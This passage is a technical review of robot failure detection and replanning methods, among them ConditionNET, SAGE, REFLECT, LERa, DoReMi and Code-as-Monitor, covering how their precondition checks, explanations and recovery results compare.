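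All of these systems need someone to write the list. In *ConditionNET*, Sliwowski and Lee (2025) trained a model to recognize preconditions and effects from recordings of a robot at work, so nobody has to define what a precondition consists of. Given a camera image and a description of an action, such as "pour juice into cup", the model outputs one of three labels: the precondition holds, the effect holds, or neither does.

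The model has two main stages. A pretrained image network first turns the picture into 256 patches. The first stage combines these into a general description of the scene, including where the objects are and whether the gripper is closed. The second stage receives the text of the action and picks out what matters to it. If the action is to put a spatula on a cutting board, for instance, the broccoli on the table is irrelevant. Removing the second stage cut anomaly detection accuracy from 0.96 to 0.62.

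Sliwowski and Lee trained the model on two objectives at once:

L = α L_condition + β L_consistency.

L_condition is the usual penalty for choosing the wrong label. L_consistency rests on the idea that one should be able to tell what the robot did by comparing the scene before and after. Let c⁻ be the model's description of the scene before an action and c⁺ its description afterwards. The difference e = c⁺ − c⁻ should then resemble the text of the action. If Sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the change in example i and the text of example j, then for a batch of B examples the main term is

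−(1/B) Σᵢ log [exp(Sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(Sᵢₖ/τ)],

where τ is a learned scaling factor. The term is small when each change matches its own text better than it matches the others. A second term makes the same comparison starting from the text. Only successful runs count here, since a failed attempt to pick up a bottle doesn't produce the change that its text describes. Adding this objective raised accuracy on anomalies from 0.92 to 0.96.

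Sliwowski and Lee recorded 406 successful and 138 failed runs in which a person steered a robot arm through picking up, placing, pouring and wiping. They also used FAILURE, an existing set of 235 recordings of a different robot. They trained on 70 per cent of the data and reported accuracy on the rest.

| Method | FAILURE: anomaly | FAILURE: label | New recordings: anomaly | New recordings: label |
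|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConditionNET | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| CLIP with a small classifier | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| DINO with a small classifier | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| FinoNET | 0.79 | – | 0.74 | – |
| TPVQA | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

CLIP and DINO are general-purpose image models, and FinoNET is an earlier failure detector that doesn't receive the name of the action. The comparison is a little unfair to TPVQA, because its VLM had no training on these robots. The VLM could answer questions about how objects were arranged, but not about whether the robot was holding something. TPVQA scored 0.76 on the new recordings, but a monitor that never reported an anomaly would score about the same, because three-quarters of those runs succeeded.

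ConditionNET is small enough to check camera images as they arrive. It took 21 milliseconds to process a batch of six actions, whereas GPT-4 took 14 seconds. The robot's program supplies the expected label at each moment, and the monitor reports an anomaly when the model's label differs for eight images in a row. But Sliwowski and Lee suspend these reports during the middle of an action, when neither label clearly applies. In one demonstration, a person pulled the robot's arm while it was pouring. The model's output changed to "neither" at the moment of the spill, but the monitor reported the anomaly only after the robot had finished pouring.

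### Conditions that never vary

ConditionNET can learn a precondition that nobody wrote down if the recordings include violations of it. For example, it can learn that pouring needs a cup from recordings in which the cup is missing and the label is "neither". People still have to supply those labels, but they don't have to think of the general rule.

If every bottle in the recordings is open, the rules "hold the bottle above the cup" and "hold the open bottle above the cup" give the same label for every image. A training objective that depends only on those labels cannot distinguish between them. Given a bottle with its cap on, the model might well classify the robot as ready to pour. It could also learn a false precondition, such as the presence of the particular table that appears in all the recordings.

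ConditionNET was slightly less accurate on paraphrased action descriptions when Sliwowski and Lee trained it on one fixed wording for each action. Its accuracy on anomalies was 0.92, compared with 0.96 when it was trained on varied wordings. They also found that the model worked poorly on types of robot missing from its training data. The robot's appearance is irrelevant to whether a cup is on the table, but training on one or two robots does little to teach the model to ignore it.

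More recordings help only if they show the relevant preconditions being violated. A common precondition, such as a door being open, will probably fail by accident now and then, but a rare one, such as a bottle not being glued to the table, may never fail in any recording. Recordings of some violations would not help, because Sliwowski and Lee assume that every anomaly is visible and that only the robot changes the scene.

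Learning the conditions also makes failures harder to explain. TPVQA can show that in_hand(plate) is false, whereas ConditionNET detects only that the precondition as a whole doesn't hold. Sliwowski and Lee name the missing explanation as a problem for future work, since the right response to a failure depends on its cause.

### What a named precondition adds

CAPE, which looks up the cause of a failed step in a written list, suggests how useful an explanation can be to a planner. A program tests each skill's preconditions against the state of the world. The language model that writes the plan receives only an error message, not the list, and proposes a corrective step. In one run on the one-armed Spot robot, the planner proposed picking up a drink and received the message that the robot was already holding a cap. It then proposed putting the cap on the door. When it received the message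 that the robot wasn't near the door, it proposed walking there.

Raman and colleagues also tested two messages besides the bare "Task Failed" message and the one that named the unmet precondition. One gave less detail than the message naming the precondition, and the other gave more.

| Message to the planner | Errors it got past (VirtualHome) | Correct plans (VirtualHome) | Correct plans (Spot) |
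|---|---|---|---|
| "Task Failed" | 26% | 41.1% | 18.3% |
| The failed action and its object | 33% | 42.2% | 20.0% |
| The same, with the unmet precondition | 42% | 42.6% | 31.7% |
| The same, with three worked examples of repairs | 64% | 47.0% | 45.0% |

Naming only the failed action and its object barely changed the share of correct plans. The worked examples raised that share in both settings, but Raman and colleagues didn't test the examples with the bare "Task Failed" message, so it's unclear how much of the gain depends on naming the precondition.

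These experiments assume that the list of preconditions is known in advance and that every skill succeeds whenever its listed preconditions hold. The second assumption rules out failures caused by an unlisted precondition.

### SAGE: a rule check before every action

*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) presents a current version of the written list. A language model divides the task into a few sub-goals and writes the steps for each. Before each step runs, about 250 lines of ordinary code test its preconditions. The code tracks where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, what it has opened and what it has switched on. "Pick" requires that the robot has found an object and is holding nothing, and putting something into a container requires that the container is open. If a plan has the robot pick up a potato before opening the fridge, the code blocks the step and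 gives the reason.

When a step fails, SAGE works out the current state by applying the expected effects of the completed steps, then has the language model rewrite only the remaining steps of the failed sub-goal. The new steps then go through the rule check. This takes at most two calls to the language model.

Bui and colleagues caused one failure in the middle of each simulated task and compared SAGE with three methods that rewrite the whole remaining plan. All four recovered every time, but SAGE averaged 1.18 calls, while the others averaged 2.87 to 3.71. Bui and colleagues argue that success rates don't show such differences. In an earlier set of 38 tasks, plans were two to three times as long as they needed to be, and robots completed them only because a retry loop let the language model try again many times.

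The recovery experiment supports the point about efficiency, since four methods with identical success rates needed very different amounts of help. But every method recovered 100 per cent of the time, which means that any reasonable new plan could repair the failures. The experiment therefore can't show whether SAGE would cope better with a precondition missing from its rules.

The rule check takes only 0.008 milliseconds per plan. Across four models, it blocked 206 actions that violated a listed precondition. For a planner that wrote its plan all at once, it raised the share of steps the simulator accepted by 10.7 percentage points. Planners that already reasoned step by step or divided the task into sub-goals gained less, and those gains could have been due to chance. All the planners were small open models, which make more of these mistakes than large ones do.

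SAGE's code does not observe the scene, so if the robot drops a plate and nothing reports it, the record will still list the plate as held. TPVQA's planner would make the same error without its VLM. In the simulator, an error message shows that an action was rejected, but a real robot would need a monitor to supply that information. Bui and colleagues have so far tested SAGE only in simulation.

A program can learn the rules instead of a person writing them. One program recovered 14 of 16 rules by trying actions in the simulator and recording which ones worked. Trying actions on purpose is a good way to handle conditions that never vary, because the program can create the missing variation itself. But rules written in terms of SAGE's five kinds of information cannot express whether a microwave already has a plate in it.

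### What a list leaves out

Checking an action against a list of known preconditions covers only the preconditions on that list. SAGE's plans satisfied the preconditions in its rules at 96 per cent of steps, yet the simulator accepted only 71 per cent. Many of the remaining failures came from object names that didn't match anything in the scene.

The domain description that Zhang and colleagues published with DKPROMPT includes a microwave, so one can compare it with the preconditions for heating soup.

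| Precondition | In the written domain? | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| The door is open when the bowl goes in | Yes | Asks the VLM |
| The microwave is empty | No | Nothing |
| The door is shut before switching on | Yes | Asks the VLM |
| There is no metal inside | No | Nothing |
| The power is on | No | Assumes afterwards that the microwave is running |

Experts wrote this list with the microwave task in front of them. They required a closed door for the microwave but not for the oven, which the robot may switch on with the door open. The robot's description of "fill" also omits that their simulator only fills empty containers. With a half-full mug, the robot would find every listed precondition satisfied, but the action would fail. The system treats fullness as something a camera can't see, so it assumes the mug is full instead of querying the VLM, and the robot would probably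 carry the half-full mug to the microwave.

Checking an action's effects gives some protection against a missing precondition. If a plate is already in the microwave and the bowl doesn't fit, the VLM can detect that the bowl is not inside. DKPROMPT then corrects its record and asks for a new plan. But every listed precondition of putting the bowl in still holds, so the planner chooses the same action again. More accurate vision won't break this loop, because the planner can't plan to take the plate out until "the microwave is empty" is on its list of preconditions.

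## REFLECT: explaining a failure from a record of the whole run

Unlike DKPROMPT's planner, a language model isn't limited to a written list of preconditions. If the prompt mentions a plate in the microwave, the model can probably work out that the plate is in the way, even if nobody wrote a rule that the microwave must be empty. The harder problem is making sure the prompt mentions the plate. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) turned a robot's recordings of a failed run into text and gave parts of that text to GPT-4, which explained the failure and wrote a plan to correct it.

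### From sensors to text

REFLECT builds its record in three layers. The first uses the robot's colour and depth images, its microphone audio, and its state, such as whether the gripper is closed.

An object detector finds objects in each colour image, and the depth image places them in three dimensions as clouds of points. Some objects can change state, and for these the image model CLIP compares the picture with a description of each possible state, such as open or closed, and the system keeps the closest match. Geometric rules then work out eight spatial relations. For example, one object is inside another if they are less than 5 centimetres apart and more than half of the first object's points lie within the other's outer shape. The result is a scene graph

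G = {N + n_robot, E},

where N contains the objects and their states, n_robot is the robot, and E contains the relations, including which object is in the gripper. The clouds of points accumulate over the run, so the graph can include something the camera saw earlier and no longer sees. To keep the text short, it covers only objects named in the plan and objects with a spatial relation to them.

For sound, the system discards the quiet stretches and labels each remaining clip s from a fixed list L:

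l* = argmax over l in L of f₁(s)·f₂(l) / (‖f₁(s)‖ ‖f₂(l)‖).

Here f₁ and f₂ turn the clip and the label into vectors, and the formula picks the label whose vector points in the direction closest to the clip's. Sound can reveal things the camera misses, such as an object falling out of view.

The second layer selects key frames, where the scene graph has just changed, the robot has just finished an action, or a sound starts or stops. A template turns each key frame into a caption with the time, the action, the visible objects and their states, the relations between them, and any sound.

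The third layer keeps only what the robot observed at the end of each subgoal, a step such as "put pot in sink".

### The order of the questions

GPT-4 receives the record in stages. For each subgoal, it first reads the short summary from the third layer and answers yes or no to whether the robot achieved the subgoal. In this step, GPT-4 acts as a success detector that reads text instead of images.

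If a subgoal fails this check, the system retrieves the captions up to that moment, and GPT-4 explains what happened and why. In one simulated run, the robot was supposed to boil water. GPT-4 accepted the first five subgoals, which ended with the robot picking up the full pot. It rejected the sixth, which was to put the pot on the fourth burner, because the gripper was empty at 00:44. The captions showed that the gripper was already empty at 00:36, when the microphone picked up the sound of something dropping. GPT-4 concluded that the robot had dropped the pot on its way to the stove.

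If every subgoal succeeded but the task still failed, the plan is probably wrong. GPT-4 then compares the plan with the final state of the scene and a description of what success looks like. In another run, the robot put the pot on the fourth burner but turned on the second. Every step had its intended effect, so a monitor that only checked steps one at a time would have missed the error.

GPT-4 plans a correction using the explanation of the failure, the original plan, the final state and the goal. When the robot had turned on the wrong burner, GPT-4 proposed turning the second burner off and the fourth one on. A separate model matches each proposed action to the closest one the robot can perform.

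### The closed fridge and the occupied coffee machine

In one simulated task, frying an egg, the robot reached the pan without an egg. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the record without going through the questions in order, its explanation was only that the gripper held no egg. With the ordered questions, the explanation included the earlier failed step, "pick up egg", and its cause, the closed fridge. When the language model summarized the whole record before explaining the failure, the summary included the failed pick-up and the empty gripper but left out the fridge door.

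The robot can't pick up the egg unless the fridge is open, but the plan left this precondition unstated. REFLECT had only a list of the states a fridge can be in, open and closed, and GPT-4 worked out without a rule that picking up the egg required the open state. REFLECT therefore takes less engineering work than CAPE or TPVQA, because listing the states objects can be in is easier than listing what every action needs.

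In the coffee task, the robot couldn't put a mug into the coffee machine because a cup was already in it. GPT-4 planned to move the cup away and then continue when it was given this explanation, but otherwise it repeated the original plan, which would have failed again. The same approach could deal with the plate in the microwave, since REFLECT's scene graph can represent one object inside another, and a language model can infer that the plate is an obstacle.

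Liu and colleagues show similar explanations of real recordings on their project page. In one, the robot turned on a microwave without closing its door. In another, the plan left out closing the fridge. In a third, an apple ended up on top of a bowl instead of inside it, and according to GPT-4's explanation, a knife lying on the bowl had probably blocked it. These are selected examples, and some are less precise. According to one explanation, the task failed because the robot dropped something that "might have been the pot or its contents".

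### How much the explanation helped

To test the system, Liu and colleagues made RoboFail, a set of 130 failed runs. They created 100 of them in the household simulator AI2-THOR by causing ten failures in each of ten tasks. For the other 30, a person operated a robot arm by remote control in a toy kitchen. An execution failure is a step that went wrong, and a planning failure is a mistake in the plan. The simulation results, in per cent, were as follows.

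| What the system used | Execution: explained | Execution: located | Execution: corrected | Planning: explained | Planning: located | Planning: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full REFLECT | 88.4 | 96.0 | 79.1 | 84.2 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| End-of-subgoal summaries only | 76.7 | 74.4 | 51.2 | 71.9 | 73.7 | 75.4 |
| A summary by the language model | 55.8 | 67.4 | 65.1 | 57.9 | 54.4 | 66.7 |
| No explanation | – | – | 41.9 | – | – | 56.1 |

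A failure counts as "explained" if most of the human judges accepted the explanation as correct, "located" if the system found the right moment, and "corrected" if the task succeeded after the new plan. The correction rates are consistent with 43 execution failures and 57 planning failures. If those counts are right, GPT-4 corrected 80 of the 100 failures with an explanation and 50 without one. Both versions faced the same failures, and a gap of 30 is too large to attribute to chance.

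This is a much clearer benefit than CAPE found in VirtualHome, where naming the unmet precondition hardly changed the share of correct plans. However, RoboFail includes dropped pots and wrong burners as well as closed doors, and the results aren't broken down by cause, so they don't show how much of the gain came from violated preconditions. The version without an explanation presumably still received the final state and the goal, which may be how it corrected half of the failures.

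A correct explanation doesn't always help the robot recover. With only the end-of-subgoal summaries, the judges accepted 33 of the 43 explanations of execution failures, but the robot recovered from only 22 of the failures. A typical explanation was that the pot was not in the gripper, which is true but leaves out that the robot had dropped it on the way. With the full record, the robot recovered from 34. For planning failures, the full record made little difference (43 of 57 corrected without it and 46 with it), because the mistake was in the plan and the final state usually showed it.

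The simulator supplied the correct identity and state of every object, so these figures measure how well GPT-4 reasons from a nearly perfect record. A real robot has to build that record from its own sensors. The simulated failures may also have been easier to recover from than real ones. In the record of the boil-water run, the dropped pot is back on a countertop, empty and clean, whereas a real robot would more likely have to pick it up off a wet floor.

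In the toy kitchen, REFLECT had to recognize objects, states and sounds for itself, and its explanations of execution failures were less accurate.

| What the system used | Execution: explained | Execution: located | Planning: explained | Planning: located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full REFLECT | 68.8 | 93.8 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| No sound | 50.0 | 68.8 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| No ordered questions | 43.8 | 81.3 | 71.4 | 78.6 |
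| End-of-subgoal summaries only | 56.3 | 62.5 | 71.4 | 78.6 |
| A summary by the language model | 37.5 | 75.0 | 64.3 | 71.4 |
| Captions from a general image model | 6.3 | 25.0 | 35.7 | 57.1 |

These percentages are consistent with 16 execution failures and 14 planning failures, so the drop from 68.8 to 50.0 per cent without sound is a difference of three recordings. The result for BLIP-2, a general image model, is more convincing. GPT-4 explained only one of the 16 execution failures from its captions, because they left out details such as whether the fridge was open or what was in the bowl.

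The real-robot table has no correction rate, so REFLECT's evidence that explanations lead to successful repairs comes entirely from simulation. An appendix table comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 repeats the explanation and location figures above in its GPT-4 row, but under different headings that make one of them, 93.8 per cent, look like a correction rate.

Other researchers have reused RoboFail as an easier test. *ThinkAct* (2025), which trains a model to reason about robot tasks, turned RoboFail's annotations into 300 multiple-choice questions. A model then only has to pick the cause of a failure, such as a closed fridge, from a list instead of identifying it unaided.

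### What the record leaves out

REFLECT examines a run after it has ended. The robot can then open the fridge and try again, but it can't undo a soup spill. REFLECT also needs a description of the goal to find mistakes in the plan and write a correction.

REFLECT also needs something else to establish that the task failed. Once every subgoal has passed, it assumes the task failed and prompts GPT-4 to explain what was wrong with the plan. GPT-4 might well find fault with a plan that had worked. RoboFail can't show how often this would happen, because it contains no successful runs. For the same reason, *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), which compares 13 models that judge robot attempts, leaves RoboFail's 30 real recordings out of its main average.

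The list of object states sets a stricter limit. REFLECT has only two states for a coffee machine, on and off. If the water tank is empty, the record will show a mug in the right place, a machine switched on, and no coffee. GPT-4 may guess the cause from general knowledge, but nothing in the record distinguishes an empty tank from a blocked pipe. Sounds have a similar problem. The formula always returns a label from its list of sounds, so an unfamiliar noise gets the closest match.

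For the bowl of soup, this vocabulary covers more than DKPROMPT's written preconditions do. It can describe a microwave as open or closed and on or off, and the scene graph can represent a plate inside it. The graph could also include a spoon sticking out of the bowl, though the model would have to infer that the spoon was metal. The vocabulary has no state for a missing power supply. It also has none for weight, so the record couldn't distinguish Inner Monologue's heavy block from a slip.

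The record can also be wrong when something other than the robot changes the scene. REFLECT removes a missing object from the accumulated scene only if the robot was handling it. If a person takes the cup out of the coffee machine while the robot isn't touching it, the cup can remain in the recorded final state, and GPT-4 may plan to move a cup that is no longer there.

Failures of low-level control are hard to explain from the record because it contains little about the movement itself. For example, a gripper ends up empty whether it closes a centimetre too far to the left or closes too early. Even a good explanation may not be in a form the controller can use. *FailSafe* (2025) argues that current vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction directly into movements, can't directly apply corrections written in language. It instead generates training data that pairs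 each failure with a corrective arm movement.

### RONAR: adding the robot's own movements

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, tried to fill part of this gap with RONAR, a system that narrates a robot's experience as it happens. Like REFLECT, it reduces sensor data to short summaries before a language model interprets them, but its summaries also cover the position, speed and effort of each joint and the outcome of every earlier subgoal. RONAR selects key moments when the camera image changes greatly, the robot makes a large movement, or the plan moves from one step to the next.

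In one run, a home robot was carrying a cup to the sink when its extended arm hit a chair. The camera image didn't show the collision, and most people in a user study thought the robot couldn't find the sink. RONAR's narration described the arm as slightly extended and the robot as turning quickly, and it included a warning about a possible obstruction. Having the arm pulled in is an unstated precondition of driving through a furnished room. REFLECT would have trouble identifying it because the scene graph doesn't include how far the arm extends.

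Wang and colleagues compared REFLECT and RONAR on 70 runs of four household tasks, using GPT-4o as the language model for both. RONAR was about 11 per cent better at both explaining and anticipating failures, and about as good at finding when they happened. When the researchers removed the joint and planning data, leaving only vision, RONAR's explanations became 19 per cent less accurate. REFLECT was at some disadvantage because the robot had no microphone, and sound had helped REFLECT in the toy kitchen. The comparison also used data that RONAR's designers had collected from one robot in one home.

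RONAR can miss the failure itself when it selects key moments. At the setting Wang and colleagues chose, it cut the average run from 1,018 frames to 30, and the frames it kept included one within 1.5 seconds of the failure only 62 per cent of the time. In the other cases, the language model had to infer what had happened from frames further from the failure.

RONAR also recommends how to recover from a failure, but no robot carried out its advice. Human experts only compared the advice with a reference answer, and during data collection a person took control of the robot whenever it could still recover. RONAR's results therefore support the claim that a richer record gives better explanations, but they add nothing to REFLECT's evidence on repairs.

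### LERa: explaining and replanning during the run

Pchelintsev, Patratskiy and colleagues (2025), in *LERa*, moved the explanation into the run. The name stands for "look, explain, replan". A separate checker reports that an action has failed, and a VLM then goes through three steps:

1. Look: from the current camera image and the name of the failed action, it describes the scene and suggests why the action failed.
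2. Explain: from that description, the instruction and the remaining plan, it works out in free text how the plan should change.
3. Replan: it writes the new plan in the format the robot can execute.

LERa needs no object detector, written preconditions or list of possible states. It can describe anything the VLM recognizes in the image, whereas REFLECT can describe only the states its designers chose. But LERa has only one image, taken at the moment of failure, and no record of earlier events. In the boil-water run, the image might show the empty gripper, but LERa would not have the sound of the falling pot.

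In the example on Pchelintsev and colleagues' poster, a robot has to chill a slice of tomato and fails to open the fridge. The VLM detects that the fridge is already open, and the new plan omits the opening step and continues with putting the slice inside. The violated precondition is that the door must be closed before the robot can open it, which is the reverse of the precondition in the egg example.

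The tests used three simulators. In VirtualHome and ALFRED, both household simulators, Pchelintsev and colleagues took predefined plans, changed the states of objects that the plans relied on, and mixed these altered tasks with the unaltered ones in roughly equal numbers. In PyBullet, a physics simulator, a robot arm moved blocks and sometimes dropped them at random. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o. The ALFRED figures are for its "unseen" split.

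| After a failed action | ALFRED | VirtualHome | PyBullet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replanning | 31.7 | 50.0 | 19.0 |
| Replan from text alone | 34.2 | 50.0 | 53.0 |
| Explain and replan, no image | 42.8 | 50.0 | 75.0 |
| Replan from the image in one step | 32.0 | 52.0 | 67.0 |
| Look and replan | 33.5 | 93.0 | 79.0 |
| Look, explain and replan | 53.6 | 94.1 | 67.0 |

The clearest result comes from VirtualHome, where the robot without replanning completed every unaltered task and none of the altered ones, a success rate of 50 per cent. Having the VLM write a new plan directly from an image raised this to only 52 per cent. When the VLM first had to describe the scene and the cause of the failure, success rose to 93 per cent, which means it repaired about 86 per cent of the altered tasks. Both versions used the same image, so most of the benefit came from working out the cause before planning.

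The separate "explain" step added almost nothing in VirtualHome but 20 points in ALFRED, where the plans are more complex. The name "explain" is a little misleading, because the "look" step already identifies a cause and the "explain" step mainly determines what to do about it.

In PyBullet with GPT-4o, the version of LERa without images completed 75 of 100 runs, while full LERa completed 67. As in Inner Monologue's noise experiments, a dropped block mostly calls for another attempt. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, full LERa did better than the version without images (86 against 72), so the order depends on the model. Omitting the "explain" step never reduced success in PyBullet with either model. The contrast with VirtualHome suggests that explaining a failure helps most when a precondition is violated and least when a skill fails by chance.

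In VirtualHome and PyBullet, every initial plan would have worked if nothing had changed or gone wrong. In ALFRED, the predefined plans succeeded only about 75 per cent of the time even without changes, mainly because they didn't allow for objects hidden in containers such as drawers. The tests therefore mainly cover plans with a false assumption about the scene, rather than plans that left out a necessary step from the start. The published examples are also fairly easy to repair. Skipping "open the fridge" because the fridge is already open is easier for a planner than realizing that it must first take a plate out of the microwave.

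LERa also depends heavily on the checker that calls it. If the checker misses a failure, LERa never examines the scene, and if the checker reports a false one, LERa looks for a problem that doesn't exist. The household and block tests above used checkers with perfect or nearly perfect information. In a further ALFRED experiment, LERa completed 46.8 per cent of tasks with a checker that was wrong about 2.5 per cent of the time. Success fell to 36.0 per cent when the error rate was 5 per cent, and to 25.2 per cent when it was 10 per cent, which is lower than the 31.7 per cent the robot achieved with the 2.5 per cent checker and no replanning.

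On a real robot arm, Pchelintsev and colleagues report successful replanning in 15 of 18 trials, but they don't compare this with simply retrying. Errors frequently came from an inaccurate gripper position, which a retry may fix. In one trial, an object detector mistook a green pear for an apple, and the robot failed to pick it up. LERa first told the robot to try again. After an unsuccessful attempt turned the pear slightly and gave the camera a different view, the VLM recognized that it wasn't an apple and removed the step from the plan.

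Many of LERa's remaining failures in the household simulators came from images that didn't show the cause clearly. In VirtualHome, the VLM sometimes mistook an open microwave door for a closed transparent one because part of the door was outside the picture. In ALFRED, which uses a first-person camera, the VLM often couldn't tell whether an image showed the inside of an open fridge, the inside of a microwave or an empty shelf. REFLECT's record of the whole run might help, since the robot may have had a better view of the appliance on its way there, but Pchelintsev and colleagues did not compare the two systems.

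## DoReMi and Code-as-Monitor: conditions written by a model and watched during the step

LERa looks at the scene only after a separate checker has reported a failure. If a robot drops a bowl of soup halfway to the microwave, a check at the end of the walk detects the drop late, and the robot has to go back for the bowl. A monitor that runs during the walk needs conditions to check, and in TPVQA and ConditionNET people list or label these. *DoReMi* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has the language model write the conditions along with the plan, and uses a VLM to check them several times a second while the robot moves.

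### Conditions that follow the plan

DoReMi calls these conditions constraints and works in a loop:

1. The language model chooses the next skill and updates the set of constraints, adding some and removing others.
2. The robot starts the skill.
3. Every 0.2 seconds, a VLM called BLIP answers a yes-or-no question about each constraint from the current camera image.
4. If an answer shows a violation, the robot stops the skill. The system adds the violated constraint to the prompt, and the language model chooses a new skill.

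Suppose a humanoid robot has to carry a yellow box from one table to another. Once it has picked up the box, the set of constraints includes "the robot is holding the yellow box", and the VLM keeps checking whether this is true during the walk. If the box falls, the planner is told that the robot is not holding it, and has the robot pick it up before walking on. The constraint is removed when the robot puts the box down, and it is not included when the robot walks without carrying anything.

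If Aₙ contains the constraints added at step n and Rₙ those removed, the set changes by

Cₙ = (Cₙ₋₁ \ Rₙ) ∪ Aₙ.

DoReMi builds its set of constraints forwards through the plan, whereas PLANEX worked back from the goal. It therefore needs the language model to remove constraints that no longer matter. For example, the step "open the fridge" adds the constraint "the fridge is open". If that constraint remains after the robot has closed the fridge on purpose, the VLM's correct answer that the fridge is not open will stop the robot unnecessarily.

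DoReMi's set of conditions can catch problems with earlier steps that a success detector misses if it checks only the latest one. While the robot stacks a blue block on a green one, DoReMi also checks that the green block is still on the red one. If the tower collapses, DoReMi reports to the planner that both blocks are out of place, and the planner starts again with the green block. In Guo and colleagues' example, a robot that only repeated its last step kept trying to place the blue block and failed.

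### Specific questions and open descriptions

A constraint directs the VLM to the detail that matters. The VLM has to consider the box to answer "Is the robot holding the yellow box?" If it is prompted only to describe the scene, it may give an accurate description, such as "a robot is walking towards a table", that leaves out the box. The general image model's captions in REFLECT's tests left out important details in the same way.

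A yes-or-no answer is also short, so the VLM can run often. When more detail would help, the system can ask a second specific question. For example, if BLIP reports an obstacle in front of the humanoid, the system asks whether the obstacle is on the left or the right, and the planner uses the answer to choose which way to turn. However, the VLM does not report problems that the questions don't mention.

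### What continuous checking gained

In simulation, Guo and colleagues compared DoReMi with their own version of Inner Monologue, which used the same VLM but checked only at the end of each step. They ran each robot-arm setting 48 times and each humanoid setting 60 times.

| Task and disturbance | Success, end-of-step checks | Success, DoReMi | Time, end-of-step checks | Time, DoReMi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
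| Arm: move a block, 30% chance of a drop each second | 100% | 100% | 4.0 s | 3.3 s |
| Arm: stack blocks, placement error up to 3 cm | 79% | 83% | 22.7 s | 16.6 s |
| Arm: the same, with a 10% chance of a drop each second | 42% | 50% | 40.2 s | 26.8 s |
| Humanoid: carry a box, 4% chance of a drop each second | 82% | 88% | 57.2 s | 43.2 s |
| Humanoid: walk through dense obstacles | 40% | 90% | 64.9 s | 41.5 s |

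Failed runs count as using all the available time, so part of the time saved in the lower rows comes from the higher success rate. Every run in the first row succeeded, so the time saved there comes only from noticing drops sooner.

The gains in success on stacking and carrying are small enough to be chance, but the gain on obstacles is not. A robot that checks only at the end of a walk has already hit whatever was in its way, and end-of-step checking had the same success rate as SayCan, which uses no feedback (40 per cent). The obstacle task is also the only one here whose constraint is not the effect of an earlier step. "Nothing is in the way" is a precondition of walking forward that the plan doesn't state.

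Guo and colleagues also worked out how much time early detection should save. Suppose failures occur at random at a rate of λ per second, a skill lasts μ seconds on average with variance σ², and detection takes Δt seconds. If the robot can recover by going back to where the failure happened, the expected saving per step is

λ(μ² + σ²)/2 − λμΔt.

For a walk that always takes 20 seconds, with an average of one drop every 50 seconds, checks that react in 0.2 seconds save 3.9 seconds per walk compared with checking only at the end of the step. Checks that react in 2 seconds still save 3.2, so very fast checking adds little when the damage is reversible. When a failure ruins the task unless the robot reacts at once, end-of-step checking loses a share 1 − E(e^(−λt)) of the runs, where λ is the average failure rate and t is the length of the step. In the same example, that share is 33 per cent.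 Guo and colleagues calculate that perfect detection and replanning would eliminate these losses, but only if the relevant condition is among those being checked.

### Code-as-Monitor: testing conditions with geometry

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Code-as-Monitor*, a paper published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025, replaced the repeated questions with a program. Suppose a robot has to carry a pan of bread to a stove without losing the bread:

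1. GPT-4o receives images from two cameras, the instruction and the outcome of the previous step. It writes the next step, a list of constraints that must hold during it (the hand grips the handle, the bread is in the pan, the pan is level), and a list for the end (the pan is above the stove).
2. ConSeg, an image model that Zhou and colleagues trained for this purpose, finds the objects and parts that each constraint involves. Depth data places them in three dimensions, and the system reduces each one to a few points, joined into lines or surfaces where needed.
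3. GPT-4o receives the images again with these points numbered, and writes a short Python function that tests the constraints.
4. While the robot moves, a tracking program follows the points, and the function runs on their current and past positions. If it detects a violation, the robot stops, and GPT-4o receives the reason and plans again.

To test whether the pan is level, the function can take three tracked points p₁, p₂ and p₃ on its surface and calculate the direction the surface faces, n = (p₂ − p₁) × (p₃ − p₁). If z is a vertical line of length one, the tilt is

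θ = arccos(|n·z| / ‖n‖).

In Zhou and colleagues' example, the pan may tilt by up to 15 degrees. The function tests whether the bread is still in the pan by checking that the distance between a point on the bread and a point on the pan stays constant.

A change in that distance shows that a failure has already happened, while a tilt can signal one before the bread slides out. Zhou and colleagues call these reactive and proactive detection. The program can detect the risk without predicting how the bread will move because GPT-4o has already decided that the pan must be level, a precondition that "move the pan to the stove" doesn't state.

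### How much better than DoReMi?

Zhou and colleagues report that, under severe disturbances, Code-as-Monitor had a success rate 28.7 per cent higher than the baselines and an execution time 31.8 per cent shorter, across three simulators and a real robot. The baseline in every setting was DoReMi, with GPT-4o in place of BLIP; some tests also included Inner Monologue. Zhou and colleagues don't show how they calculated either figure, so the separate results are easier to interpret. The 28.7 is probably a difference in percentage points, because they use "%" that way elsewhere.

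| Task | Success, no monitor | Success, DoReMi | Success, Code-as-Monitor | Time, DoReMi | Time, Code-as-Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks, 30% chance of a drop at each step | 21.7% | 76.7% | 88.3% | 34.2 s | 25.4 s |
| Stack blocks, placement error up to 3 cm | 15.0% | 40.0% | 63.3% | 54.2 s | 36.8 s |
| Sweep half of 40 blocks into an area | 0% | 16.7% | 75.0% | 16.6 s | 16.4 s |
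| Put a pen in a holder | 17.5% | 22.5% | 47.5% | 177.8 s | 101.9 s |
| Stand a book on a shelf | 30.0% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 127.2 s | 93.1 s |
| Pour tea | 17.5% | 0% | 40.0% | – | 174.6 s |
| Real robot: someone moves the object | 0% | 79.2% | 95.8% | 67.3 s | 46.3 s |
| Real robot: someone takes the object from the hand | 0% | 69.2% | 93.3% | 72.1 s | 61.5 s |

The block tasks were run in the CLIPort simulator, and the pen, book and tea tasks in OmniGibson. Each success rate for the OmniGibson tasks is an average over 40 runs across one undisturbed and three disturbed settings.

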